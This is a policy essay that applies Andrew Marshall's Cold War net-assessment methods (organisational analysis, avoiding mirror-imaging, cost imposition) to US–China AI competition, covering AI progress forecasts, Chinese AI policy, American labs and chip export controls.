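Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's clusters of graphics processors, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, while China had 15 percent. China educates close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, although the United States attracts the most talented. China's share of researcher education will affect the supply of specialists for decades. Shares of computing power could change sooner, because a country can buy or make chips faster than it can educate people, and chips fall out of date within a few years.

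Model capability and the price of using a model change quickly, so an assessor can give a range for them only one or perhaps two years ahead. Beyond that, it is more useful to ask which country could run a good model on the largest scale in 2031, whatever the best model is by then. The answer depends mainly on chips, electricity and trained staff, which analysts can project that far ahead.

The two groups can still affect each other. If AI helps engineers design chips or get more work out of existing ones, the supply of chip plants will matter less than it seemed. Institutions can also speed up under pressure. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec, speaking to The Cipher Brief, pointed to Ukraine, which has used AI in autonomous drones and adapted it during the war. A procurement system that takes ten years in peacetime may move faster after a first defeat, so a projection of the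 slow variables should include what could speed them up.

### Forecasts that change within a quarter

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to revise its expectations every quarter. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone comes when a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

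Less than three months later, the group sharply revised its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this an even chance before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

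Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own research. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November.

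Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR saw nothing that would hold progress back over the next twelve months, but said it wasn't confident of this. Together, this seems like weak evidence for such a large change in a forecast.

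Segal reports that many leaders of AI laboratories think models will keep improving at a predictable rate as companies add compute and data, and that this could produce AI better than people in every field within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical, and progress may depend on new breakthroughs or run into unexpected bottlenecks.

Records of real work help a little. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay of November 2026, argues that work inside OpenAI and Google is messier than METR's tasks and that models manage much shorter pieces of it. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. The essay is right that the level is well below METR's longest readings. The growth is less reassuring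 for sceptics, because the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But the essay finds that the length of task agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October.

An assessor can't settle the dispute, but can write down beforehand which events would shift the judgment:

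- METR's staff start to use tests that AI models have designed.
- Outside researchers see Anthropic's redacted evidence and agree, or disagree, with METR.
- A laboratory's progress keeps speeding up while its compute stays level.
- Military units begin to use new models within months of their release.

The fast variables probably need review every quarter, and the slow ones once a year. Old versions should stay on file, since the AI Futures Project's August forecast is now useful mainly as evidence of how much a careful group's views can change in three months.

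Some findings don't depend on the speed of progress. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to the METR report, offers a good test: a plan is bad if it depends on the decisive events coming after 2027, or if it has no fallback when they come later. American dependence on chips made in Taiwan is a weakness whether those events come early or late, and so is poor security at the laboratories. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the method for training a very advanced model, and perhaps the model itself, which would nearly eliminate its lag, however long. China's larger electricity supply, however, gives it an advantage only if the competition lasts long enough for Chinese companies to obtain the chips to use it.

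### If there is no long competition

Some people who work on AI risk think the decisive period could be over before a long-term assessment is of any use. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that if AI starts improving itself in a feedback loop, the resulting systems could easily overpower human civilization. Faster progress would also make short leads matter more. If the doubling time fell to one month, a four-month lag would be a factor of 16, and the leader could have an overwhelming advantage before its rival had absorbed the previous model.

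In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to. He is less sure that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For that to happen, better models would have to add enough research labour to produce each round of improvements faster than the last. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Anthropic's doubled pace suggests to him that compute has not been a tight limit so far, but it could become one, and he considers acceleration to superintelligence "far from inevitable". Mother Jones reports that even most people worried about extreme risks think those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

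A fast transition would shorten the period an assessment covers, but the assessment would remain useful. Each country's starting position would still come from factors that change slowly, such as its installed chips and power and how carefully its laboratories guard their models, and an assessor can compare those now. Much would also depend on how soon each government learned that the acceleration had begun, and Segal notes that the leading laboratories understand what they are building better than regulators do.

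## Studying the rival as a set of organisations

How soon a government learns that AI progress has accelerated, and how it responds, depends on which of its offices have the information and what each office wants. Marshall thought almost everything a rival state does depends on its organisations in this way. He argued in a 1972 RAND report, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, that states act through large organisations, which can attend to only a few problems at once, tend to repeat what they have done before, and compete with one another for money. A state's behaviour is therefore partly predictable, and often not the best choice for the country as a whole.

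RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), a German translation of the report's preface and summary, gives the argument in brief. Marshall considered it either demonstrably false or highly doubtful that each side's new weapons quickly prompted a response from the other, as many writers on the arms race assumed. The more serious classified studies had found that the two sides reacted to each other slowly and in complicated ways, because each had a fixed budget in the short run and internal disputes that delayed and diluted its responses. He wanted intelligence agencies to pay more attention to how Soviet forces, like American ones, resulted from decisions by many organisations with conflicting aims.

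Marshall had reached this view by working with Loftus on the history of Soviet forces from 1945 to the early 1960s. He explained in 1966 that other analysts usually started with a doctrine or goal they attributed to Moscow and deduced the weapons from it, but the history didn't fit that approach. In Stalin's last years Soviet military journals contained little new doctrine, yet almost all the revolutionary programmes began then, including atomic weapons and missiles. After his death officers debated doctrine at length, but the forces changed very little. Marshall called it an "intellectualist fallacy" to explain a government mainly by what its leaders are thought to believe. When a Soviet tank marshal argued against spending more on rockets, American analysts classed him as a conservative, but Marshall thought he was probably speaking for the tank forces.

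Marshall turned to research on business firms for a better model, especially the work of Richard Cyert and James March, two American scholars of organisations. He took three ideas from it about how organisations behave. Leaders usually choose from a short list prepared by their subordinates, and may take the first option that seems good enough. Organisations avoid uncertainty, which is greater in military planning than in business. They also draw general lessons from a single very good or very bad experience, then rule out alternatives because of it.

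According to Balzer (2024), Loftus and Marshall concluded that the German invasion had predisposed the Soviets to spend heavily on air defence and on nuclear weapons for use in nearby theatres. The Soviet army controlled the strategic missiles at first, and it didn't share the US Air Force's interest in striking another continent. An analyst who knew only that Moscow wanted to deter Washington would not have predicted this emphasis on shorter ranges.

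In a RAND planning game, players took the American or Soviet side and designed its forces year by year within a budget. Even when the rules restricted how they divided the money, they scrapped obsolete weapons unusually fast and spent more on research and new equipment, and less on people and upkeep, than real governments did. Their forces served one coherent policy, which real forces seldom do.

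Most of a military budget funds existing programmes, so an analyst can forecast a rival's forces four or five years ahead just by assuming those programmes will continue. Beyond that, Marshall wrote, a forecast requires an understanding of how military organisations make decisions, which nobody had in 1966.

### The bomber bases

The standard illustration of Marshall's argument is a forecast that RAND got wrong. Early in the Cold War, its analysts expected the Soviet Union to build new bomber bases along the Trans-Siberian Railway, deep in the interior. Their reasoning was good. Bombers were gaining range, so they no longer had to be near the border. The railway could bring fuel and spare parts, and American bombers would have had to fly much further to attack the bases.

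The Soviet air force instead used airfields near the edge of the country, which were much easier to attack. It had built them when its aircraft had shorter ranges. An organisational explanation starts with what already existed, such as runways, fuel tanks, housing, and commanders who knew the area. To move, the air force would have needed money and construction crews that other parts of the government also wanted.

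The analysts might have predicted better had they looked at their own country. At the time, the US Strategic Air Command planned to fly many of its bombers from exposed overseas bases, until a RAND study led by Albert Wohlstetter showed how vulnerable this made them. RAND had predicted that the Soviet air force would do what RAND would have advised, even though the US Air Force had not.

Both habit and range can explain the Soviet choice of bases near the border. Soviet bombers before the Bear and Bison could not have flown to the United States and back from deep inside the country. When the Soviet Union deployed those two intercontinental bombers later in the 1950s, it put most of them at interior bases and used airfields in the Far East for staging. The case is good evidence that an analyst should find out what a rival has already built, but weaker evidence that the Soviet choice was foolish.

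### Seeing the balance as the rival sees it

Mirror-imaging is hard to avoid because it feels like common sense at the time. In the 1950s American estimators expected the Soviet Union to build a large fleet of intercontinental bombers, as the United States had done. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), the bomber gap never appeared, partly because Soviet planners were concerned first with the countries near their own borders. The estimators had misjudged what the Soviet Union wanted bombers for, so better information about the bombers' unreliable engines would not have corrected the mistake.

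An analyst can guard against this by working out how the balance looks to the rival's planners, using their own measures. That requires asking which war they expect, what they count, and who supplies their figures.

Marshall gave an example from the 1958 Surprise Attack Conference, where Western and Soviet delegations discussed how to give each other warning of an attack. The Western side thought the danger came from missiles and long-range bombers, and wanted to monitor those. The Soviet side argued that nobody could launch a surprise attack without first mobilising ground forces and moving them forward, so it was enough to inspect a narrow zone in Central Europe. Each delegation spent the conference trying to correct the other. Marshall thought the West could have offered, at least as a tactic, to let Soviet inspectors watch Western ground forces if Western inspectors could watch Soviet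 missiles. Nobody proposed this, because negotiators were used to giving both sides the same rules.

The opposite mistake is to treat a rival as so foreign that ordinary motives explain none of its actions. Soviet and American generals both wanted larger budgets, and much of Marshall's model applies equally well to both countries.

### What China is pursuing in AI

An assessor following Marshall's rule would first look at what Chinese leaders measure. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main numerical targets are for adoption. The State Council wants the use of what it calls new-generation intelligent devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and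 intelligent society" by 2035. It set no date for AGI, although many American officials and executives describe the competition over AI as a race to AGI.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping similarly called for AI development oriented towards applications, and for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. The AI Plus plan also encourages open-source development, which lets a factory or a local government adapt an existing model instead of building its own.

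On this reading, Beijing mainly wants higher productivity and less dependence on foreign technology. If it judges itself by these aims, it could think it was doing well while Chinese companies' best models stayed some months behind American ones. American analysts who report only that gap would then misjudge how confident Chinese leaders are and how much they would give up to close it.

There is also evidence for the other reading. In 2017 the State Council said that China should become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which would be hard to do without taking the lead. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which was set up in 2020 with government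 support, uses it to mean AGI.

Some Chinese companies have been more explicit about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI. In February 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI the primary objective of the company's AI strategy and announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Executives have reasons to say such things to investors and recruits, but American executives have the same reasons, and analysts generally believe the Americans.

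The two readings are compatible if the state and the companies want different things. Marshall's model suggests starting from that assumption, and China's record supports it. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content, proposed strict rules for generative AI that would have made companies guarantee the truth of their training data. In July seven agencies, including the economic planning and industry ministries, issued a final version that softened this requirement and exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. Two years later Xi publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Provincial officials had been copying the central government's priorities because doing so attracts money and promotions.

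Chinese companies seem to have begun releasing open models for their own reasons, and the government seems to have endorsed the practice later. DeepSeek was publishing its models in 2023, well before AI Plus. Liang explained the practice mainly as a way of attracting talented people and earning respect, and Alibaba has an obvious interest in free models that bring customers to its cloud service. Open release may since have become a state strategy for making the world depend on Chinese technology, but an analyst who assumed it began as one would repeat the error that Marshall and Loftus found in explanations of Soviet weapons.

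It is hard to tell whether China emphasises adoption because its leaders prefer it or because American export controls leave its companies short of chips. One test would be how the companies used additional chips. They would serve more customers if the leaders care mostly about adoption, and concentrate the chips in a few very large training runs if the leaders are racing to build more capable models. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company buys, but not reliably how it divides them between the two uses.

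Outsiders cannot see what the Politburo says in private about AGI or what the army is building, so the lack of public evidence for a secret national project is weak evidence against one. A very large project would be harder to hide because it would need chips, power and hundreds of researchers, many of whom are known abroad by name. An assessor could watch for the state pooling several companies' chips in one laboratory, leading researchers who stop publishing, or companies that all stop releasing their models openly at the same time. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, so the assessor should look for several together.

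The public record up to 2025 suggests that the Chinese state mainly aims to spread the use of AI, while some leading Chinese companies aim to build AGI. The published documents deserve only moderate weight, because Soviet doctrine was a very poor guide to Soviet weapons. They are better evidence of what provincial officials will try to report to Beijing than of what Chinese leaders would do if AGI suddenly seemed close.

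### Is the United States one competitor?

Executives at a few companies, with their investors and suppliers, decide how large the next American AI model will be. Officials in Washington do not, although the title of the White House's July 2025 AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, implies a single competitor. The table shows who normally makes some of the important decisions in each country.

| Decision | United States | China |
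|---|---|---|
| How much compute to put into a new model | Company executives, limited by investors' money | Company executives, limited by access to chips |
| Whether to publish a model's weights | The company | The company, though public services must satisfy content regulators |
| Which chips may cross the border | The White House and the Commerce Department | Trade and internet regulators, who can discourage purchases |
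| Where data centres get their power | Utilities, state regulators and the companies | State-owned grid companies, central planners and provinces |
| Which AI the armed forces use | The Pentagon, under contract with private suppliers | The Central Military Commission and the services |

Treating the United States as a single actor can be misleading, as its policy on chip exports shows. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chips sold to China. Nvidia, which designs the chips, has argued that the controls cost it sales and encourage Chinese competitors. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. By August it had allowed the sales to resume in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December President Trump said that he would allow exports of a more powerful chip for 25 percent. To explain these changes, an analyst in Beijing would have to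 consider Nvidia's lobbying, the trade negotiations then under way and Trump's liking for deals, as well as some officials' argument that the sales would keep China dependent on American chips. An analyst who assumed one rational planner might attribute the changes to that last aim alone.

Laboratories also need to be studied as organisations. Training a frontier model costs a great deal before the model earns any money, so a laboratory has to keep its investors confident and its customers subscribed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed out a rival product within months. In December 2025, with Google's models doing well, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI and postponed other projects to focus on improving ChatGPT. Both companies were responding to an American competitor. An analyst who attributed the pace of American releases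 to events in China would have missed the immediate cause in each case. Executives nonetheless have an interest in citing China when they lobby Washington.

Some AI companies have financial ties to their competitors. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and supplies it with chips. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and sells its own AI products to some of the same customers. These ties make it hard to predict who would gain if one laboratory fell behind, and they give each company reasons to compete less aggressively with certain rivals.

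An assessor can also study a laboratory's safety commitments. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A single careless competitor, American or Chinese, could therefore weaken OpenAI's precautions. Commitments can also cross borders. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, joined Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But a company head's promise may conflict with what the product managers are paid to achieve. To judge the promise, an assessor needs to know who can delay a release and whether anyone has done so.

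Whether the United States counts as one competitor depends on the balance under study. In a comparison of armed forces it largely does, because the Pentagon chooses what to buy and commanders give orders. In a comparison of the best models, the competitors are several companies that share a government, a pool of engineers and a supply of chips. The government can make them act together through export rules, large contracts or emergency powers over industry, and it might do so quickly after a war or a serious AI accident. An assessor should therefore list the American and Chinese companies separately and note what would make either government take control of them.

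Treating a rival as several organisations can change a forecast. A single competitor that believed it was far ahead might slow down. Four companies with roughly equal models probably would not, even if China were years behind, because each would still fear being overtaken by the other three.

### Where the approach fails

Marshall and Loftus had about fifteen years of Soviet military history to work from, much more than anyone studying a frontier laboratory has. DeepSeek and Elon Musk's company xAI were both founded in 2023, and others have changed their ownership, leadership or purpose since then. Organisations need time to develop the settled habits that Marshall's forecasts relied on. A laboratory of a few hundred people that listens to its founder may also change direction in a week, which an army can't do.

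Most of these organisations are closed, and the access that Anthropic gave METR in 2026 was unusual. Chinese laboratories publish many technical papers, but these rarely explain why managers chose a project or who opposed it. Former employees and leaked memos help, though people who leave have often lost an internal dispute.

The assessor may also put too much weight on bargaining between organisations. The Soviet General Staff could overrule the separate services, and the air defence force often lost when it lobbied for its own interests. In China the party can overrule companies. Regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start. If Xi decided that AGI was an urgent national goal, the preferences of provinces and companies would have much less influence.

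The most serious weakness of this approach is that an analyst can explain almost anything by internal politics once it has happened. The Soviet air force stayed at its old bases, supposedly because organisations resist change. If it had moved to the interior, an analyst could have said that its commanders wanted a large construction budget. An explanation that fits either outcome gives no reason to trust the next forecast.

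The remedy is to write the forecast down first and make it specific enough to be proved wrong. AI Plus sets percentage targets without defining precisely what counts as use. The organisational model implies that provinces will report success by 2027 whatever happens in their factories, because officials are rewarded for meeting the number. That forecast is right if reported adoption passes 70 percent while independent surveys of firms find only occasional use, and wrong if many provinces admit to missing the target. The model also implies that Chinese AI companies will keep buying or renting Nvidia chips where they can, even while regulators urge them to use domestic ones, because their existing software runs on Nvidia's. If they switch promptly while Nvidia chips are still better and available, the state has more control over them than the model assumes.

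## Finding asymmetries and raising a rival's costs

If an analyst can predict that a rival's organisations will keep spending money on something of little use, a strategist can try to make them spend more on it. The diagnosis then becomes a competitive strategy, a plan that sets one's own lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses. The aim is often cost imposition, which means acting so that a rival spends more in response than the action cost.

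A strategist starts with an asymmetry that will probably last, such as a border too long to guard cheaply, and predicts how the rival will respond to an attempt to exploit it. The strategist also plans a reply, because the rival's response could otherwise leave the strategist's own side worse off than before.

Pentagon planners tried to make this reasoning routine in the 1980s. According to *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990), they thought the best opponent was a reasonably rational one, whose behaviour they could predict. They believed that a strategy worked best when it encouraged the opponent to do what he was already inclined to do, that every advantage is temporary, and that sometimes the United States should not compete at all.

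### The burden ratio

Whether a response is expensive depends on what each side can afford. A burden ratio can express this by dividing the rival's added spending, as a share of its economy, by one's own added spending, as a share of one's own economy.

Suppose a country with an economy of 1,000 spends 10 on bombers, and a rival with an economy of 500 responds by spending 20 on air defence. The bombers cost the first country 1 percent of its economy, and the defences cost the rival 4 percent of its own. Even if the rival spent only 6, it would spend a larger share of its economy than the first country, 1.2 percent.

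The calculation counts only added spending. If the rival would have spent 15 on air defence anyway, the bombers caused only 5 of the 20. If the first country needed half of its bombers for other reasons, only 5 of its 10 counts. The table shows how much these assumptions change the result.

| Assumption | Own added spending | Rival's added spending | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the spending on both sides is new | 10 (1 percent) | 20 (4 percent) | 4 to 1 |
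| The rival would have spent 15 anyway | 10 (1 percent) | 5 (1 percent) | 1 to 1 |
| One's own side would have spent 5 anyway | 5 (0.5 percent) | 20 (4 percent) | 8 to 1 |
| Both would have spent those amounts anyway | 5 (0.5 percent) | 5 (1 percent) | 2 to 1 |

Nobody can observe what the rival would have done otherwise, so any historical ratio is partly a guess. The ratio also leaves out what the money buys. Spending 20 on missiles may be a good bargain if they can stop the bombers, but it is a waste if they can't. And a rival that already devotes a quarter of its economy to its armed forces will find another 4 percent much harder to bear than one that devotes a twentieth, which is one reason Marshall cared so much about the total Soviet burden.

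### What the Soviet armed forces cost

American estimates of the share of Soviet gross national product (GNP, roughly the yearly output of the economy) that went to defence differed enormously.

| Estimate | Share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|
| CIA, before its 1976 revision | 6 to 8 percent |
| Marshall, September 1975 | 10 to 20 percent |
| CIA, after the revision | 11 to 13 percent |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, published in 1986, for the early 1980s | 15 to 17 percent |
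| Robert Gates, a senior CIA official in the 1980s, by instinct | 25 to 40 percent |

Marshall gave his reasons in a letter from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) to the staff of a congressional committee. He separated two questions that people often confused. Comparing the size of the Soviet and American efforts requires a common set of prices. Measuring the burden on Soviet society requires Soviet prices, because the burden is what Soviet citizens gave up.

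Estimates of the Soviet defence burden depend on whether they are made in rubles or dollars. *Many Burdens of Defense* puts the same Soviet programmes at about 8 percent of GNP in rubles and 11 percent in dollars. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the Soviet effort in 1976 about one-third above American spending. Part of that gap comes from valuing Soviet conscripts at American rates of pay, when they cost the Soviet treasury very little.

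Soviet prices were misleading too, because officials set them. Marshall pointed out that conscripts' low pay hid the value of the work they would otherwise have done. The military sector took the best scientists in several fields without paying their full worth. In factories that made both military and civilian goods, managers reportedly allocated overheads in proportion to labour costs, which shifted expenses onto the civilian products. Civilian ministries and voluntary organisations paid for a military training programme for teenagers that had an estimated 75,000 to 100,000 instructors.

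Estimating the size of the Soviet economy was as hard as estimating its military spending. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018) recounts an example from an article published that year by Marshall and Abram Shulsky, a former Senate and Pentagon official. Soviet managers whose targets were set in square metres of glass made the glass thinner, so reported output rose but more of the glass broke. If such practices made the economy look larger than it was, they also made the military's share of it look smaller.

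In 1976 the CIA obtained new information and roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defence burden. The change came mainly from prices: Soviet factories were less efficient at making weapons than the agency had assumed, a possibility Marshall had raised the year before. The Soviet army had the same tanks as before, but each one now seemed to have cost the country more. The new figure also helped resolve what the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* called the "GNP paradox". An economy half the size of America's was supporting military programmes at least as large, so its defence share should have been about twice the American share, which was between 5 and 6 percent of GNP in 1976.

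The higher figures from Gates and others are harder to judge. Gates described his as an instinctive belief, and even with official American budgets, a RAND team in the 1950s could assign only about half of US Air Force spending to particular missions. Anyone who claims to know the Soviet share to within a few points is probably overconfident. The evidence supports Marshall's narrower claim that the CIA's figure of 6 to 8 percent was much too low.

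Marshall also thought economists were asking too narrow a question. Ideology, history and bureaucratic interests affected how Soviet leaders perceived the cost of defence, and a cost they didn't notice would not change what they did. This seriously limits any strategy of raising a rival's costs, because the burden ratio measures economic loss whether or not leaders notice it.

American leaders paid attention to the burden. In June 1977 a staff member told President Carter that long-term economic problems might begin to affect Soviet foreign policy, and Carter wrote "may be most important of all" in the margin. But the United States was also paying for the competition. The historian Trachtenberg quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who complained in 1990 that Washington had overestimated the Soviet economy for forty years and had gone into debt in the 1980s to arm against the Soviet Union.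 If Moynihan was right about the economy, the Soviet burden was heavier than the CIA believed, but some of the American spending was unnecessary.

### American bombers and Soviet air defence

The best-known example of cost imposition is the American bomber force. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited defences against ballistic missiles. American officials saw little point in stopping bombers when missiles could get through, and by the mid-1970s the US Army had closed nearly all its anti-aircraft missile sites at home. Soviet leaders kept building theirs. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon estimated that they had almost 10,000 launchers to defend the country against air attack, while the United States had about 300 long-range bombers.

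An analyst who assumed that Moscow would reason like Washington would not have expected this. Part of the explanation is the German attack of 1941, which destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. Another part is that the air defence force was a separate service with its own budget to protect, the kind of organisation Marshall had told analysts to study.

Geography and physics made Soviet air defences expensive. A bomber can cross a long border anywhere, so the defender has to watch all of it. Ground radar can't detect aircraft far beyond the horizon, and its range against an aircraft grows only with the square root of the aircraft's height. Ground-level radar can detect a bomber at 10,000 metres from about 410 kilometres away, but one at 100 metres from only about 41. A line of radars along a border would need roughly ten times as many stations to catch low-flying aircraft. American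 crews began practising low-level attacks around 1960, and in the early 1980s the air force added cruise missiles, which are small and fly low. Soviet engineers responded with low-altitude missiles and with interceptors whose radar could pick out targets against the ground.

According to Andre, Defense Secretary Weinberger's annual reports in the 1980s cited the bombers' ability to penetrate Soviet airspace as a successful competitive strategy, along with American work on finding submarines. Marshall was more cautious about the precedents. In the cases he knew, he said, "little staff work was done, little detailed analysis", and the people involved had found the benefits almost self-evident. They may have roughly estimated what each side would spend, but nobody seems to have calculated anything like a burden ratio before the decisions.

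The strongest case for American influence concerns the kinds of weapons Soviet planners bought. They built new defences in response to particular changes in American aircraft and tactics, and money spent on radar in Siberia was not available for tanks in Germany. Andre lists drawing an opponent's money into less threatening forces among the aims of competitive strategies.

Total Soviet spending didn't rise and fall with American spending. Marshall's 1975 letter reported that the Soviet effort had grown steadily since at least 1964, although American spending fell from 1969 to 1973. In the following decade the mismatch reversed. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported in 1986 that, by official American estimates, growth in Soviet military spending had slowed from 1974. President Reagan's large increase in American spending didn't produce a Soviet increase of the same size.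 Gates had suggested that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s may have found the foreign threat manageable and their existing level of weapons purchases sufficient. If he was right, threats affected Soviet budgets, but Soviet leaders judged for themselves how large the threats were.

The Soviet Union would have wanted air defences even without the American bombers to defend against, because Britain, France, China and American squadrons based in Europe and Asia all had aircraft that could reach it. The American bombers probably made the system larger and more elaborate, but nobody knows by how much. It is also unclear how much of the bombers' price to count, because the US Air Force wanted them for nuclear deterrence and conventional war. The burden ratio could have been well above 1 to 1, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

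The strategy carried a danger that cost ratios leave out. From 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. American aircraft were meanwhile probing Soviet borders, and in April 1983 navy planes reportedly flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils, north of Japan. That September a Soviet interceptor shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory by mistake, killing all 269 people aboard. American strategy didn't cause the airliner's error, but Soviet air defence commanders had recently let an intruder escape, which gave them a reason not to hesitate. In a nuclear crisis, leaders who fear a surprise attack have a similar reason to launch their missiles early.

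### The Competitive Strategies Initiative

Weinberger announced in February 1986 that competitive strategies would be a major theme of his department. Marshall had proposed similar ideas to several defense secretaries. Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had been Marshall's colleague at RAND, helped persuade Weinberger to adopt them.

Andre's history covers the four years that followed. A council of the department's leaders, chaired by the secretary, chose subjects for small task forces. In July 1987 fifteen people began studying a conventional war in Europe, and they reported three months later. They favoured sensors, communications, unmanned delivery vehicles, special munitions and simple weapons such as mines, and said little about manned aircraft, which the armed services wanted most.

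A war game committee then tested these proposals with two computer models of combat and two exercises in which a team played the Soviet side. In November 1988 it reported that the proposals would strengthen deterrence. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, disagreed in its May 1990 report, *Computer Simulations Did Not Clearly Validate Competitive Strategies*. One difficulty was that the models couldn't easily separate the effect of the new tactics from that of the new equipment.

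The committee also had too little time to run its models repeatedly under different assumptions. It was not asked to work out whether the department could afford the proposals, or what the department would have to give up to pay for them. A later study was supposed to test Soviet countermeasures, but the Pentagon office responsible stopped after the first phase. The main reason to expect the strategy to work was that a Soviet response would cost more than the American systems, and the initiative therefore never established whether that was true.

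Andre blames much of the failure on the Joint Staff, which serves the military chiefs, and on the armed services, which feared for their budgets. In November 1988 the deputy secretary ordered the initiative to stop assessing secret weapons programmes. By January 1989 the initiative had practically stopped functioning. Norman Augustine, an industrialist who led an outside panel on the subject, wrote to the new defence secretary, Richard Cheney, about its future, but Cheney's staff didn't pass the letter on. The Soviet position in Eastern Europe then collapsed.

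Andre worked for a contractor, and the Competitive Strategies Office sponsored his review, so his account of its opponents should be read with some caution. The chiefs reasonably asked the department not to change its budget because of preliminary war games. Still, Marshall's general view of military organisations also applied to the Pentagon, where a plan that threatened each service's favourite equipment was unlikely to survive a change of secretary.

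Soviet officials took the initiative more seriously than many Americans did. Soviet newspapers and journals published scores of articles attacking it between autumn 1987 and the winter of 1988. The articles show that officials were worried, but not that they spent more money. American planners expected Moscow to look for a cheaper response, using arms control negotiations to limit the new Western weapons. A strategist who considers only military responses can easily overestimate a rival's costs.

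### Controls on AI chips

Denying a rival something it needs can also raise its costs. In August 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, told President Reagan that Western credit, food and technology were helping Moscow keep up its military spending. Clark argued that withholding them would press Soviet leaders to move resources to civilian uses.

When the Biden administration introduced controls on AI chips in October 2022, it said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips for military uses. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. These aims are to deny China the technology and delay its progress, so any extra spending the controls force on Chinese companies is a side effect, though some officials may welcome it.

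The controls have not cut China off from AI computing power. Its share of the world total is much smaller than America's, but estimates of that share can miss chips that Chinese companies hide or rent abroad.

Smuggling of AI chips into China is substantial, though outsiders can only estimate it. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China through intermediaries. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about the "leakage" of chips and, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*, blamed the Commerce Department for acting slowly against suspected intermediaries.

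Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters will need a licence to supply any data centre, or group of linked ones, that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide. Exporters also need licences for five countries where the department sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, though some American-owned companies are exempt.

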